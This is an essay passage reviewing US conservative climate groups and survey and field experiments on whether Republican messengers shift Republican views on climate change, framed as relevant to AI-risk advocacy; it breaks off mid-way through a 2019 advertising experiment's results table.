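# Conservative climate groups as a test of messenger strategies, and what they suggest for AI risk

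## The groups and the idea they tested

Republicans and Democrats in the United States disagree sharply about climate change, and the gap between them in national polls has grown since 1997. Since about 2010, a number of groups on the political right have tried to narrow it from the Republican side. They call themselves the eco-right, which covers conservative and libertarian organisations that favour action on climate or conservation. Their working idea is that Republicans distrust the people who usually argue for climate action, so conservatives should make the case instead.

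Some people who worry about AI risk (the chance that advanced AI systems cause severe harm through misuse, loss of human control or concentration of power) would like more conservatives to voice that worry. The eco-right has been trying to do something similar with climate change for well over a decade, so its record is also relevant to AI risk.

*Clean Energy Conservatives and their Opponents* (Collomb 2026) draws on the scholars Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright for one account of how this distrust arose. After the Rio summit of 1992, many conservatives saw the call to cut emissions as an attempt to make the regulatory state respectable again. Some Republicans did not share this view, including Senator John McCain, who tried three times in the 2000s with his Democratic colleague Joe Lieberman to pass a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and let companies buy and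 sell permits. But a voter who does see climate policy as a new way to justify big government has a reason to discount an environmental group's warning before considering it, because the group seems to want the regulation anyway.

A messenger strategy is an attempt to change a group's views by choosing a speaker the group trusts, rather than by changing the message. *What We Stand For*, the statement of purpose of republicEn, one of the best-known eco-right groups, expresses this idea directly. It opens with the question "Are you one of us?" and then assures readers that nobody should have to give up conservative values to protect the environment.

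A trusted speaker could matter in two different ways. One is a source effect, which is the difference in persuasion between the same message from two different speakers. To measure it, a researcher could show the same paragraph about warming to two random halves of a sample of Republicans, naming a Republican congressman as the author for one half and a Democrat for the other. If the readers who saw the Republican's name agree more, the gap is the source effect. One reason researchers have given for expecting such an effect is that a Republican who speaks up on climate takes a political risk, and listeners may find him more believable for it (Euronews, 2018).

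An elite cue is a signal from a party's politicians or leading figures about where the party stands. Supporters use it to form their own view, so it works without much persuasion. Most people have no time to work out what they think of a carbon tax, but they can use their party leaders' opposition to it as a shortcut. A former congressman can be a credible speaker, but he can't easily signal where the party stands, especially when a president from his own party is signalling the opposite.

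The best-known groups all changed the message along with the messenger, talking about free enterprise and American leadership, and some also changed the proposed remedy. So if Republicans did warm to one of these groups, we couldn't tell from the group's history alone whether the messenger was the reason.

### Three versions of the strategy

Bob Inglis, a Republican who served six terms in the House of Representatives for South Carolina, launched republicEn at George Mason University in July 2012, two years after losing his seat in a Republican primary. The group took its present name in 2014. According to Mason 4C's *republicEn*, a profile from the university's climate communication centre, Inglis was once a critic on climate change and later came to advocate a carbon tax. The group's audience is conservative voters, and Inglis still meets them in person. republicEn's *EcoRight News* lists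 him as a speaker at a Lumpkin County Republican gathering in November 2026 and then at a Republican women's club in South Carolina.

In its *Carbon Tax FAQs*, republicEn calls for a carbon tax that meets two conditions. The tax must be revenue-neutral, meaning that the government returns all the money through cuts in other taxes or payments to households. It must also come with a border carbon adjustment, a charge on imports based on the carbon emitted in making them, so that American firms don't lose out to competitors in countries without a comparable carbon price.

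The Climate Leadership Council worked through senior Republicans. The council's *Our Story* dates its beginnings to 2017, when its founder, Ted Halstead, published *The Conservative Case for Carbon Dividends* with James Baker and George Shultz, both former Republican secretaries of state, and other prominent Republicans. The paper urged the incoming Trump administration to adopt a carbon tax consistent with free-market principles. Large companies and environmental organisations then joined as founding members, and thousands of economists endorsed the approach.

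A carbon dividend is a tax or fee on carbon emissions whose revenue the government pays back to residents in equal shares. Fossil fuel producers pay the tax at the mine, pipeline or refinery and pass at least some of it on in higher prices. republicEn cites an estimate that a tax of $25 a ton would add about 21 cents to a gallon of gasoline and $11 a month to the average household's electricity costs. Because everyone receives the same payment, a household that uses less fuel than average tends to come out ahead. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, expected poor and middle-class households to receive far more in dividends than the tax would cost them.

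College students, among them Benji Backer, founded the American Conservation Coalition in 2017 to prove there was a conservative case for climate action. Its members are mostly right-of-centre students and young professionals, and it reported reaching 100,000 grassroots members in 2025 (American Conservation Coalition, *ACC Reaches 100,000 Grassroots Members in 2025*, 2026). When the environmental magazine Grist profiled the group in January 2025, its top three priorities, which did not include a carbon tax, were nuclear energy, faster permits for energy projects, and beating China in "all-of-the-above" energy production, including more oil and gas.

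The messengers are a convert who addresses voters, retired statesmen who address the party's leaders, and young activists who adopt the party's own priorities. Each approach depends on different conditions to succeed.

Inglis needs a large source effect because he reaches voters one audience at a time, and those voters would then have to press their representatives. It helps that he changed his mind in public and lost office soon afterwards. Baker and Shultz could hope for a shorter route through the party's leaders. If those leaders had taken up the dividend plan, their endorsement would have been the elite cue, and Republican voters might have followed without reading the paper. But retired statesmen have prestige and no votes to trade, and a new leadership may not regard them as speaking for the party.

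The coalition asks its listeners to change their views less than the other groups do. Its chief executive, Danielle Butcher Franz, told Grist that nobody has to accept a progressive climate agenda to reduce emissions. That makes it easier to talk with a Republican senator, but it also makes the group's effect harder to measure. A party that already wants more nuclear plants and quicker permits may vote for them whether or not a conservation group argues for them, and the closer the group's programme is to the party's, the less its messengers have left to change.

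### The other groups, and who pays

Several other organisations belong to the same movement:

- ClearPath, which a North Carolina entrepreneur created in 2014, tries to convince conservative voters and policymakers that climate action is compatible with their principles. It favours federal support for new technology such as advanced reactors and carbon capture.
- Citizens for Responsible Energy Solutions lobbies for clean-energy tax credits and endorses Republican candidates who engage with climate.
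- The Niskanen Center is a free-market-oriented think tank that works on carbon policy, among other subjects.
- The R Street Institute is a centre-right think tank that Euronews counted among roughly a dozen national groups rallying around proposals to fight global warming.
- The Evangelical Environmental Network makes the case to evangelical Christians.

The field is small. Conservative organisations receive less than 1 percent of climate funding, according to one analysis cited by The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Some of that money comes from foundations that also fund mainstream environmentalism, such as the MacArthur Foundation, and critics on the right have emphasised this. Capital Research Center's *Green Watch*, a conservative watchdog, describes the eco-right as a few dozen nonprofits "attempting to rebrand environmentalism and global warming ideology as conservative values" with liberal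 donors' money.

A messenger strategy depends on the audience accepting the speaker as one of its own, and the charge, fair or not, is aimed at that acceptance. An opponent who can persuade the audience that the speaker works for the other side doesn't have to rebut anything the speaker says about carbon or temperature.

### Four outcomes

Whether the strategy worked depends on which of four outcomes is measured. The most basic is whether Republicans believe that warming is real and that humans cause it. The second is issue salience, or how much climate change matters to voters when they choose a candidate. The third is support for a policy, which has to be a specific one because almost everyone favors clean air in general. The fourth is what officeholders do, where votes and laws count for much more than speeches.

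People who come to believe in the problem may not start to care about it, those who care may not back a remedy, and those who back one may not get their representatives to enact it.

People can believe in climate change without making it a priority when they vote. A Republican can accept everything climate scientists say and still vote on inflation, and a congressman who knows this risks little by ignoring that voter's views on carbon.

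Belief need not bring support for a policy either, and the eco-right itself is the best example. Collomb read the public statements and posts of four conservative energy groups from January 2024 to election day that November. Two of them, ClearPath and Citizens for Responsible Energy Solutions, said unequivocally that cutting greenhouse gas emissions should be a priority. Yet neither backed a carbon tax. ClearPath said nothing about one, and Citizens for Responsible Energy Solutions supported a congressional resolution against it. Both also favoured more pipelines. Both groups' declared mission is conservative climate policy, but on the carbon tax, which Inglis and Baker thought the most conservative measure of all, they were closer to the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm, one of the two hostile groups in the study, than to republicEn.

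Collomb uses a distinction from the scholar Willem Van Rensburg that helps explain how this can happen. Evidence sceptics deny that the climate is changing, process sceptics doubt how scientific institutions reach their findings, and response sceptics object to the policies. Many Republicans in Congress had given up evidence scepticism by the early 2010s but kept blocking Democratic climate bills. A messenger who convinces listeners about the science may therefore still not win their support, if their objection was to the policies.

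Officeholders also don't reliably act on what they say or on what their supporters want. Axios (2023) credited conservative climate groups with a large part in getting Republicans to drop climate denial, but described the result as "subtle rhetorical shifts" and warned that the groups' ties to the party leadership might be weakening. In October 2025, less than nine months into Trump's second term, E&E News' *Where are the climate Republicans?* found that lawmakers who still promoted renewable energy were increasingly isolated in the party. People inside the movement have noticed, and nearly two-thirds of respondents to a 2026 republicEn poll said that contacting Congress about climate and energy had very little impact or none.

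Policies that cut emissions can also pass without anyone changing their mind about climate. Chris Barnard, the American Conservation Coalition's president, told Grist that if Republicans pass a bill to boost nuclear power for economic or security reasons, it is still a win. If the aim is lower emissions, he has a point, because the motive for a bill doesn't change its effect on emissions. But such a bill is weak evidence that anyone changed a Republican's mind about climate. In late 2026 the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill to speed up permits for building projects, and republicEn congratulated the senators responsible. According to Green (2026), in *How a Republican Conservation Group Became a Data Center Booster*, the bill would also make data centres easier to build, and AI and fossil fuel companies lobbied for it alongside the coalition, so senators had plenty of reasons to vote for it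 that didn't come from climate messengers.

### Why the record is not an experiment

The eco-right's work had no comparison group. An experimenter would have sent conservative messengers to some randomly chosen Republicans and kept them away from the rest, but the eco-right worked on one national party. During those years the party also changed its leader and fought over energy prices, while well-established conservative groups campaigned against climate action.

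Simple counts mislead for the same reason. The American Conservation Coalition has grown fast from about 5,000 members in 2021, but its membership count includes young conservatives who already cared about the environment as well as converts. The Conservative Climate Caucus, a group of House Republicans that Representative John Curtis started after a hike with the coalition's leaders, had more than 80 members in January 2025. By October 2026 it had 66, and Davidson and Cama (2026), in *Conservative climate movement faces a blue wave wipeout*, reported that up to a third of those could be gone after the midterm elections. Alex Flint, who runs a conservative group working to cut carbon emissions, told Davidson and Cama that these Republicans would lose "not because of that issue, but because it's a wave election". Such members often hold swing districts, where a reputation for caring about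 climate is useful and where seats change hands first. Changes in the caucus's size, whether growth or decline, are therefore weak evidence of how well its message worked.

The three groups also share friends and advisers and work on the same few hundred politicians, so they don't amount to three separate trials of the strategy. In the Grist profile, the economist Matthew Burgess called the American Conservation Coalition probably the most important advocacy group behind whatever movement there had been among Republicans, and Eli Lehrer, the president of R Street, vouched for its impact in Washington. The coalition's *Board of Directors* page lists Lehrer as a director and Burgess as an adviser. Carlos Curbelo, a former Republican congressman who introduced a carbon tax bill in 2018, is another adviser. Burgess and Lehrer may well be right about the coalition, and they know it better than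 most outsiders do.

Failure would be as hard to interpret as success. The eco-right has had under 1 percent of climate funding, so its history is consistent with either a good idea that had too little money to show results or a weak idea that wouldn't have worked at any budget.

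## Why a conservative messenger might persuade, and what survey experiments found

The main difficulty with the eco-right's history as evidence is that the speaker, the message and the party all changed together. Survey experiments avoid this problem, and several teams have used them to test whether Americans respond differently to a climate message when a Republican delivers it.

There are at least six reasons to think the speaker matters. They lead to different predictions about what happens when one Republican speaks up and most of the party doesn't, which is the eco-right's usual situation.

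### How the speaker could matter

The simplest reason a messenger might persuade people is credibility. Hardly anyone checks climate claims personally, so people judge the person making them. *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications about Climate Change* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) uses a standard model of persuasion in which listeners either work through the argument (the central route) or rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems competent and impartial (the peripheral route). If this kind of credibility is what matters, a Republican politician has no special advantage, because he is not an expert. A climate scientist should be more persuasive about droughts, and a general should be more persuasive about threats to national security.

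A conservative messenger might also persuade through shared identity. People take part of their sense of who they are from their groups, and they tend to trust fellow members and interpret information in ways that protect the group's beliefs. If this explains the messenger's influence, any recognisable Republican should persuade other Republicans more than an equally well-informed Democrat would, whatever his expertise, and he should have no advantage with Democrats. But Republicans may stop seeing him as one of them if he endorses what they regard as a Democratic cause.

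Speaking against one's apparent interest can also make a messenger more persuasive. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?*, suggest that Republicans who speak out on climate may persuade people because doing so is both rare and risky. They cite Inglis's primary defeat as an example of the risk.

A Republican's call for climate action could be more persuasive than a Democrat's because it is rarer. Suppose a listener starts at even odds that warming is dangerous. She thinks a Democrat would call for action 90 percent of the time if it were dangerous and 80 percent of the time if it weren't, so hearing that call should raise her estimate only to about 53 percent. Suppose she also thinks a Republican would make the same call 20 percent of the time if warming were dangerous and 5 percent of the time if it weren't. His call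 is four times as likely in the dangerous case, so it should raise her estimate from 50 to 80 percent.

This reasoning applies to Democratic and independent listeners as well as Republican ones. It stops working when listeners have another explanation for the Republican politician's speech, such as liberal donors or a swing district, because the politician might then have given it even if warming were not dangerous.

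Elite cues work without any of this inference. John Zaller, a political scientist, gave an influential account of them in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, a person must first receive a message, which means noticing and understanding it, and then accept it. The chance that it changes her mind is the product of the two:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, if received)

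People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also know which side each one comes from and reject those that clash with their loyalties. To use invented numbers, suppose a Republican who ignores the news has a 10 percent chance of receiving a Democrat's climate message and a 60 percent chance of accepting it if she does. Her chance of changing her mind is then 6 percent. For a Republican who follows politics closely, the figures might be 80 and 5 percent, which gives a 4 percent chance. Someone in between, at 50 and 30 percent, is the most likely of the three to change her mind, with a 15 percent chance.

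When party leaders agree, attentive supporters on both sides hear the same message and their views tend to move together, but when leaders disagree, the views of the most attentive supporters move furthest apart. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research centre, points out that partisans grew apart on climate even as the scientific consensus became clearer. Zaller's model would lead us to expect this if voters were following their leaders and not the science.

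This is discouraging for the eco-right unless Republican leaders join in. One dissenting congressman adds little to the messages Republicans receive, and the Republicans most likely to hear him also know that the party's leaders disagree.

An out-group cue is a signal from the opposing party's leaders, which can push people away from the position those leaders endorse. A Republican may know only that prominent Democrats support a climate bill, and that may be enough to put him off. If out-group cues are the main source of Republican scepticism, a Republican endorsement will do little by itself, because Democrats will go on endorsing the same thing. In that case, the eco-right might gain more from prominent Democrats saying less than from Republican endorsements.

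The last of the six is solution aversion, which means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the remedy usually proposed for it. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named the idea in 2014. A Republican who expects every climate warning to end in new regulation has a motive to doubt the warning, and a new speaker who also wants regulation doesn't remove that motive. But when a conservative warns about warming, listeners may assume that he favors a market-friendly remedy, so their apparent trust in him could be relief about the policy.

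Almost all of these explanations could account for Republicans agreeing more with a Republican than with a Democrat who makes the same argument. Comparing the Republican with an unnamed speaker is more informative because it can show whether the Republican gained support or the Democrat lost it. Comparisons with experts and the reactions of people outside the party also help to distinguish between the explanations.

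### Beliefs about climate science

Benegal and Scruggs tested their idea on 1,338 people from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service where people do small online tasks for pay. Everyone read an article in which James Inhofe, a Republican senator, dismissed climate science. For some the article ended there, while others also read a correction from either scientists, Democrats or Republicans.

The corrections cited the same findings from the United Nations climate panel and contained the same remark, that it was time to defer to the experts. They differed only in whether they attributed the remark to the climatologist James Hansen, the Democratic senator Sheldon Whitehouse or the Republican congressman Chris Smith.

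The Republican correction was the most effective at persuading readers of the scientific consensus, although the size of the effect depended on the reader's party. UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change* reported that the result held regardless of political affiliation. That would support the idea that speaking against one's interest makes a messenger more persuasive, since shared identity can't explain why a Republican would persuade Democrats.

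Still, only about a fifth of the sample was Republican, an average of fewer than 70 people per version. The pilot study, with 969 people, shows how uncertain results from groups of this size are. Republicans who read only a denial by Senator Mitch McConnell rated their belief in the evidence for climate change at 6.4 out of 10 on average. Those who also read a correction averaged 7.6 if it came from Republicans, 7.2 if it came from the UN panel and 6.5 if it came from Democrats.

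The Republicans' advantage over Democrats is large, but their advantage over the UN panel is 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 0.9, so the pilot can't show that Republicans persuade their own side better than scientists do. Democrats who read the Republican correction were slightly less inclined to blame human activity than Democrats who read only McConnell's denial. The pilot's corrections also differed in wording because Benegal and Scruggs used real quotations, so they standardised the text in the main study.

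Bolsen and colleagues compared more kinds of speaker. In July 2018 they showed 1,850 people, also from Mechanical Turk, a short appeal for energy efficiency and renewable energy. The appeal warned about either environmental damage or national security, and they attributed it to climate scientists, military leaders, Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress, or just "some groups". About 56 Republicans saw each of the ten combinations.

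The table gives the results for Republican respondents. Each number is the difference from Republicans who read the same appeal attributed to "some groups". The two threat questions used a scale from 1 to 5, and the others a scale from 1 to 7.

| What Republicans were asked | Environmental appeal, Republican leaders | Environmental appeal, Democratic leaders | Security appeal, Republican leaders | Security appeal, Democratic leaders |
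|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to the environment | +0.50 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Threat to national security | +0.18 | −0.21 | +0.22 | +0.19 |
| Climate change is happening | +0.43 | +0.12 | +0.09 | −0.44 |
| Scientists agree on human causes | +0.60 | +0.04 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Politics drives the research | −0.12 | +0.59 | −0.96 | −0.50 |
| Human-caused warming is a hoax | −0.16 | +0.60 | −0.51 | −0.29 |
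| Support for energy laws | +0.51 | +0.07 | +0.18 | +0.20 |

Republican leaders seem to have helped. When they made the environmental appeal, Republicans saw a greater threat to the environment and more agreement among scientists. Republicans were also almost a full point less likely to think that politics drives climate research when the leaders made the security appeal. But no single belief changed clearly under both appeals. If a Republican speaker raised belief in general, we would expect the results for the two appeals to be more alike.

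Bolsen and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which measure how often chance would produce a difference at least that large in one direction, and they marked results with a probability below 10 percent. This standard is lenient because they marked differences in both directions, so about one comparison in five would be marked even if the speaker made no difference. Among Republican respondents, they marked 9 of the 42 comparisons for scientists, generals and Democrats combined, about as many as expected by chance. For Republican leaders, they marked 5 of 14, all in the hoped-for direction, where one or two would be expected by chance. The questions overlap, so these aren't independent tests, but the pattern favours a real effect of Republican leaders and gives much less reason to believe the other speakers had one.

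This matters most for the Democratic speakers. Bolsen and colleagues emphasise that when Democratic leaders made the environmental appeal, Republicans became more likely to call human-caused warming a hoax and to see politics behind the research. When Democratic leaders made the security appeal, Republicans became less likely to do either. An aversion to Democratic speakers should not reverse like that unless the subject of the appeal matters a great deal.

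Expert messengers didn't help much either. In the whole sample, including Democrats and independents, climate scientists made the security appeal less effective on several questions. But among Republicans who read the environmental appeal, scientists raised perceptions of scientific consensus by 0.54 points, nearly as much as Republican leaders did. Military leaders raised concern about national security in the whole sample, but when they made the security appeal, they didn't raise support for energy laws.

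A smaller experiment suggests that which messenger persuades Republicans more may depend on what is measured. In *Optimizing climate change communication*, Seyranian, Lombardi and colleagues (2022) had Californian students read an adapted newspaper editorial by James Hansen, and told them that its author was either a Republican or a Democrat. Only 43 of the students they analysed were Republicans. On a 7-point scale of how serious and urgent climate change seemed, these Republicans moved by 0.67 points after reading a supposed Republican and by 0.35 after reading a supposed Democrat. On a 10-point scale of how plausible they found statements about climate science, the supposed Democrat persuaded them more, moving them by 0.72 points compared with 0.44 for the supposed Republican.

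Seyranian and colleagues had predicted this split. They argue that people turn to their own group on matters of opinion and to outsiders on matters of fact, since outsiders are less likely to share their mistakes. But no group had more than 24 Republicans, so one or two unusual students could have produced the difference. Only 55 percent of participants in the Republican condition could say afterwards that the author was a Republican. Seyranian and colleagues discounted this because the results came out as predicted, which isn't a good reason when the results themselves are in doubt.

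### Support for climate policies

A party's endorsement also seems to affect whether people support a climate policy. Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman (2018), in *Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship*, told people which party endorsed a policy and which opposed it. In a replication with 1,178 people, Democrats supported the policy more than Republicans did, but the gap was wider when Democrats endorsed it and Republicans opposed it than when Republicans endorsed it and Democrats opposed it.

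The study also found that party labels affected people who believed in climate change at least as much as people who didn't. So a group that persuades Republicans that warming is real can still lose their support for a remedy if a party leader calls it a Democratic scheme. Democrats and Republicans who knew more about the policy were also further apart on it, as Zaller's model would suggest, since well-informed people are better at recognising which party backs a proposal.

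Ehret and colleagues also found that the party labels changed what people thought others supported, which helped explain the change in their own support. A conservative speaker might therefore do more good by showing Republicans how many others agree with him than by arguing well, which is harder for a lone dissenter. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the labels' effects, because the experiment randomly assigned the labels but not people's beliefs about their fellow voters.

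*Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, a companion article by Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018), goes further and concludes that the parties are disagreeing with each other as well as about the climate. Most Republicans in its national surveys of 2014 and 2016 believed in climate change, though less firmly than Democrats.

The experiments favored the conservative messenger in one respect, by pairing Republican endorsement of the policy with Democratic opposition. A Republican reader then had two reasons to like the policy, his own party's support and the other party's dislike. In actual climate politics he rarely has the second reason, because Democrats usually welcome a Republican who supports climate action, and that welcome may itself be an out-group cue.

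A newer experiment was about solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. Most Americans have no settled view on it. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (Magistro, Debnath and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,123 registered voters. Respondents rated several combinations of the speaker's party, his occupation (researcher or podcaster), and whether he presented the technology as an addition to emission cuts, a substitute for them or an excuse to avoid them.

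The speaker's party had by far the largest effect. Republicans' trust in the speaker averaged 3.04 out of 10 when he was a Democrat and 4.07 when he was a Republican. Their support for geoengineering rose only from 3.48 to 3.85, about a third of the gain in trust. Democrats responded similarly to speakers from their own party, which suggests that the effect comes from shared identity rather than something peculiar to Republicans.

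The argument made no meaningful difference to Republicans, and neither did the speaker's job. They trusted podcasters about as much as researchers, which does not fit well with the idea that a speaker's credibility comes from expertise.

Democrats trusted a Republican speaker more than Republicans did, giving an average score of 4.51. When Magistro and colleagues asked which policies people preferred, Republicans' answers barely changed with the speaker. They most often chose neither geoengineering nor emission cuts. A Republican speaker made them somewhat warmer towards an unfamiliar technology, but left them about as unwilling as before to do anything about the climate.

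Earlier research had also found weaker effects on policy support than on concern. *Counteracting climate denial* (Mendy, Karlsson and Lindvall, 2024) reviewed 65 articles published up to the end of 2021, 27 of which tested an intervention. It identified three experiments on trusted elites and resistance to climate policy. Messages from conservative politicians and military sources raised support for emission cuts among conservative students. Among conservatives in general, messages from military sources raised belief in climate change and concern about it, but not support for policy.

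In Bolsen and colleagues' experiment, a Republican speaker raised Republicans' support for energy laws by 0.51 points on a 7-point scale with the environmental appeal and by 0.18 points with the security appeal. The source effect, strictly speaking, is the difference between the Republican speaker and a Democratic one, which was 0.44 points for the environmental appeal and zero for the security appeal. Even the larger difference is small, and it is too uncertain to rule out zero.

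### Backlash against Democratic leaders

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, give a serious reason to doubt that a Republican endorsement will be enough to persuade Republicans. They argue that Republicans turned against climate science largely in reaction to Democratic leaders. If they are right, much of the Republican opposition was provoked by the people who did most to publicise climate change.

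Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986. They then used software to count party leaders' messages about climate change in the news. Scepticism moved with these messages, especially those from Democrats, and this was also true among Republican supporters.

A historical pattern like this can't establish causation. Democratic leaders talk most about climate when they're trying to pass a law, which is also when conservative groups campaign against it and its costs become concrete. Solution aversion would then produce the same pattern, because Republicans would be reacting to the bill rather than to the Democrats promoting it. To get firmer causal evidence, Merkley and Stecula added an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans from Mechanical Turk. They concluded from the polls and the experiment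 together that cues from the opposing party matter. This supports the view that Democratic cues did some harm, but it doesn't show how much of the partisan divide they explain.

Republican speakers could still help even if there is a backlash against Democrats. But the backlash would limit what the eco-right can achieve alone, because conservative speakers can't control how often Democratic leaders talk about climate.

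### Why the results conflict

A Republican speaker helped in Benegal and Scruggs's experiment, but in the geoengineering survey one had almost no effect on Republicans' policy preferences. Merkley and Stecula report a backlash against Democratic leaders, while Bolsen and colleagues found signs of a backlash with only one of the two appeals they tested. Some of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons.

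The experiments use different baselines. Benegal and Scruggs compared readers of a Republican correction with readers who had seen only a Republican denial. If the denial made readers more doubtful, part of the correction's effect may have been to undo that doubt. Magistro and colleagues compared a Republican speaker with a Democratic one, without an unnamed speaker as a control, so their 0.37-point difference in support could be a gain from the Republican, a loss from the Democrat, or both. Bolsen and colleagues set a more demanding test by comparing a Republican with an unnamed speaker who made the same appeal.

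The experiments also measured different outcomes. It is fairly easy to get someone to report that scientists agree, because a short text can supply that fact. General doubt is harder to shift, and policy preferences are harder still, because they also involve taxes, jobs and party loyalty. The results conflict less if we expect a Republican speaker to do well at conveying scientific agreement and poorly at changing policy preferences.

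Sample size probably explains much of the rest. As a share of the full scale, the gain among Republicans was about 13 percent in Benegal and Scruggs's pilot, with around 60 Republicans per group. In Bolsen and colleagues' experiment, with groups of about 56, it was 10 to 12 percent for the two beliefs that rose most clearly under the environmental appeal. In the much larger geoengineering survey, support rose by less than 4 percent, even though comparing against a Democratic speaker should have widened the gap. The studies covered different subjects and asked different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

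But this is also what we'd see if the true effect were small. With about 56 Republicans per group, the estimated effect on support for energy laws had to reach roughly 0.7 points to pass a conventional two-tailed test. If the true effect were 0.2 points, the experiment could have detected it only by greatly overestimating it. Because clear findings are easier to publish, readers see such overestimates more often than null results. The geoengineering survey is therefore the better guide, and it points to a modest gain in trust, a smaller gain in support, and little change in the policies people prefer.

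Another difference is who the Republican was. Bolsen and colleagues attributed their appeal to leaders in the House and Senate, so they tested both an elite cue and a source effect. Neither Inglis nor a 25-year-old activist is a party leader. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what would happen if the leadership changed its mind than of what a former congressman can do while it hasn't. Seyranian and colleagues came closer to the second case by using an anonymous author who simply belonged to the party, but their sample included only 43 Republicans.

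### What a single exposure cannot show

In a survey experiment, nearly everyone completes Zaller's first step, receiving the message, because they have agreed to read it. The experiment therefore measures only whether they accept it. Outside a survey, most Republicans never hear a climate speech by a conservative. If a message raises support by 4 points among Republicans who hear it, and one in twenty hears it, support in the party as a whole rises by 0.2 points.

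Surveying people right after they read a message also inflates the results. People answer survey questions partly from whatever is on their minds, such as an article they have just read saying that Republican leaders are worried about the climate. The article may change their answers without changing their views, and a week later they may have forgotten it. Bolsen and colleagues called for research on how long such effects last.

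The closest evidence isn't encouraging. Mendy and colleagues describe forums in which sceptics discussed climate scenarios and softened their positions, but had returned to their original ones when interviewed a year later. The forums were far more intensive than reading a paragraph attributed to a senator. They were also a different treatment, so they don't show how quickly the effect of a trusted speaker fades. Repetition might make that effect last longer, but an experiment with a single text can't test this.

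Most of these experiments also included no reply to the messenger. In Benegal and Scruggs's experiment, a correction followed the denial, and nobody responded to the correction. A Republican who takes up climate change in public can expect replies from other Republicans, and some will claim that liberals pay him or that he was never a real conservative.

Experiments suggest that a reply can weaken a climate message. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* found that telling people politics had contaminated the science undermined the effect of a statement about scientific consensus for nearly all partisans, including Democrats. A conservative messenger might be harder to discredit than a scientific body, because it's less plausible that he wants the regulation. Or he might be easier to discredit, if his audience believes the complaints about the eco-right's liberal donors. The experiments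 on speakers didn't test this, because they didn't include attacks on the messenger.

Survey experiments also hold everyone else's behavior constant. The largest benefit of a respected Republican speaking out might be that other Republicans feel free to follow, until voters are hearing the same thing from many people they trust. That effect may be the eco-right's best hope, but a survey can't capture it. Nor can a survey capture party leaders punishing the first Republican to speak in order to deter others, or the influence of a president such as Trump, whose effect on Republican opinion researchers have studied separately.

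Finally, respondents could agree that climate change threatens the environment without having to rank it against inflation or choose a candidate. To learn whether conservative speakers can change opinion among people who didn't sign up to read about the climate, researchers have to test messages on voters outside a survey, as they did in a 2019 advertising campaign in two House districts.

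## The 2019 advertising campaign in two House districts

In the summer of 2019, a team from Yale and the University of Cincinnati tested conservative climate speakers in a field experiment. They ran online videos for a month in some zip codes of two House districts but not in others, then asked people in both groups of zip codes about global warming. Matthew Goldberg, Abel Gustafson, Seth Rosenthal and Anthony Leiserowitz reported the results in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021), published in *Nature Climate Change*.

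Republicans in the zip codes where the videos ran were 7 to 16 percentage points more likely to accept that warming is real, worry about it or expect harm from it, depending on the question. Goldberg told The Christian Science Monitor that the big takeaway was "that it works" (*GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*). The experiment is probably the best evidence for the eco-right's strategy, but its numbers are less certain than the coverage suggested.

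### The videos

The videos came from New Climate Voices, a campaign featuring four people conservatives might trust. Bob Inglis, the former congressman who founded republicEn, argued that climate action doesn't have to mean bigger government. Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general, called climate change a threat to the country and said rising seas affected at least 19 American bases. Jerry Taylor, a Republican and then president of the Niskanen Center, explained why he no longer thought climate change was a liberal hoax. Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian, talked about her faith.

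Partnership for Responsible Growth's *Conservatives Speak on Climate* lists six videos from the test. In two of them, Hayhoe also takes a more conventional approach and just explains the science, including why past changes in the climate don't make the present one natural.

The experiment measures the combined effect of the speakers and their messages, compared with no advertising. It can't isolate the effect of the speakers because no group of zip codes got the same messages from a Democrat or an unnamed narrator. If Republicans learned something from Hayhoe's explanation of the science, they might have learned it from a secular scientist too.

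### How the experiment worked

The campaign ran in two politically mixed districts, Missouri's 2nd, near St. Louis, and Georgia's 7th, near Atlanta. The researchers chose them partly because people who live among neighbours with other views tend to be easier to persuade.

Centro, an advertising technology company, ran the campaign. *How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism* (Etter-Krause, 2021), the company's own account, describes how Centro combined voter files with statistical models to find people who were neither believers in climate change nor hardened deniers, then aimed the videos at them on Facebook, YouTube and other websites.

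The Journalist's Resource, which summarises research for reporters, gives the fullest description of the design. The researchers randomly assigned zip codes to receive the videos or not. They surveyed 1,600 people before the campaign, which ran from July 19 to August 20. Afterward they surveyed a different 1,600, half from zip codes assigned to receive the videos and half from the others. The second sample included 540 Republicans, 418 Democrats and 502 independents. People in the advertising group received an average of about seven videos.

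Using new people for the second survey helped avoid a possible bias, since someone who has already answered a string of questions about global warming may pay more attention to an advertisement about it. But it also meant that the researchers could only compare two groups of people and couldn't track whether any individual's views changed.

The videos were also randomly assigned to places rather than people. A respondent counted as exposed if he lived where the videos ran, even if he had scrolled past all of them. That should make the measured effect smaller than the effect on people who actually watched, which makes gains of this size more surprising.

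### The results and their margins

The table shows results for the questions where The Journalist's Resource gives percentages for both groups. The last column is a simple margin of error, calculated by assuming that each party's respondents split evenly between the two kinds of zip code.

| Group and belief | Without videos | With videos | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans: warming is real | 33% | 40% | +7 | ±8.1 |
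| Republicans: humans cause it | 19% | 29% | +10 | ±7.2 |
| Republicans: it will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | +16 | ±7.8 |
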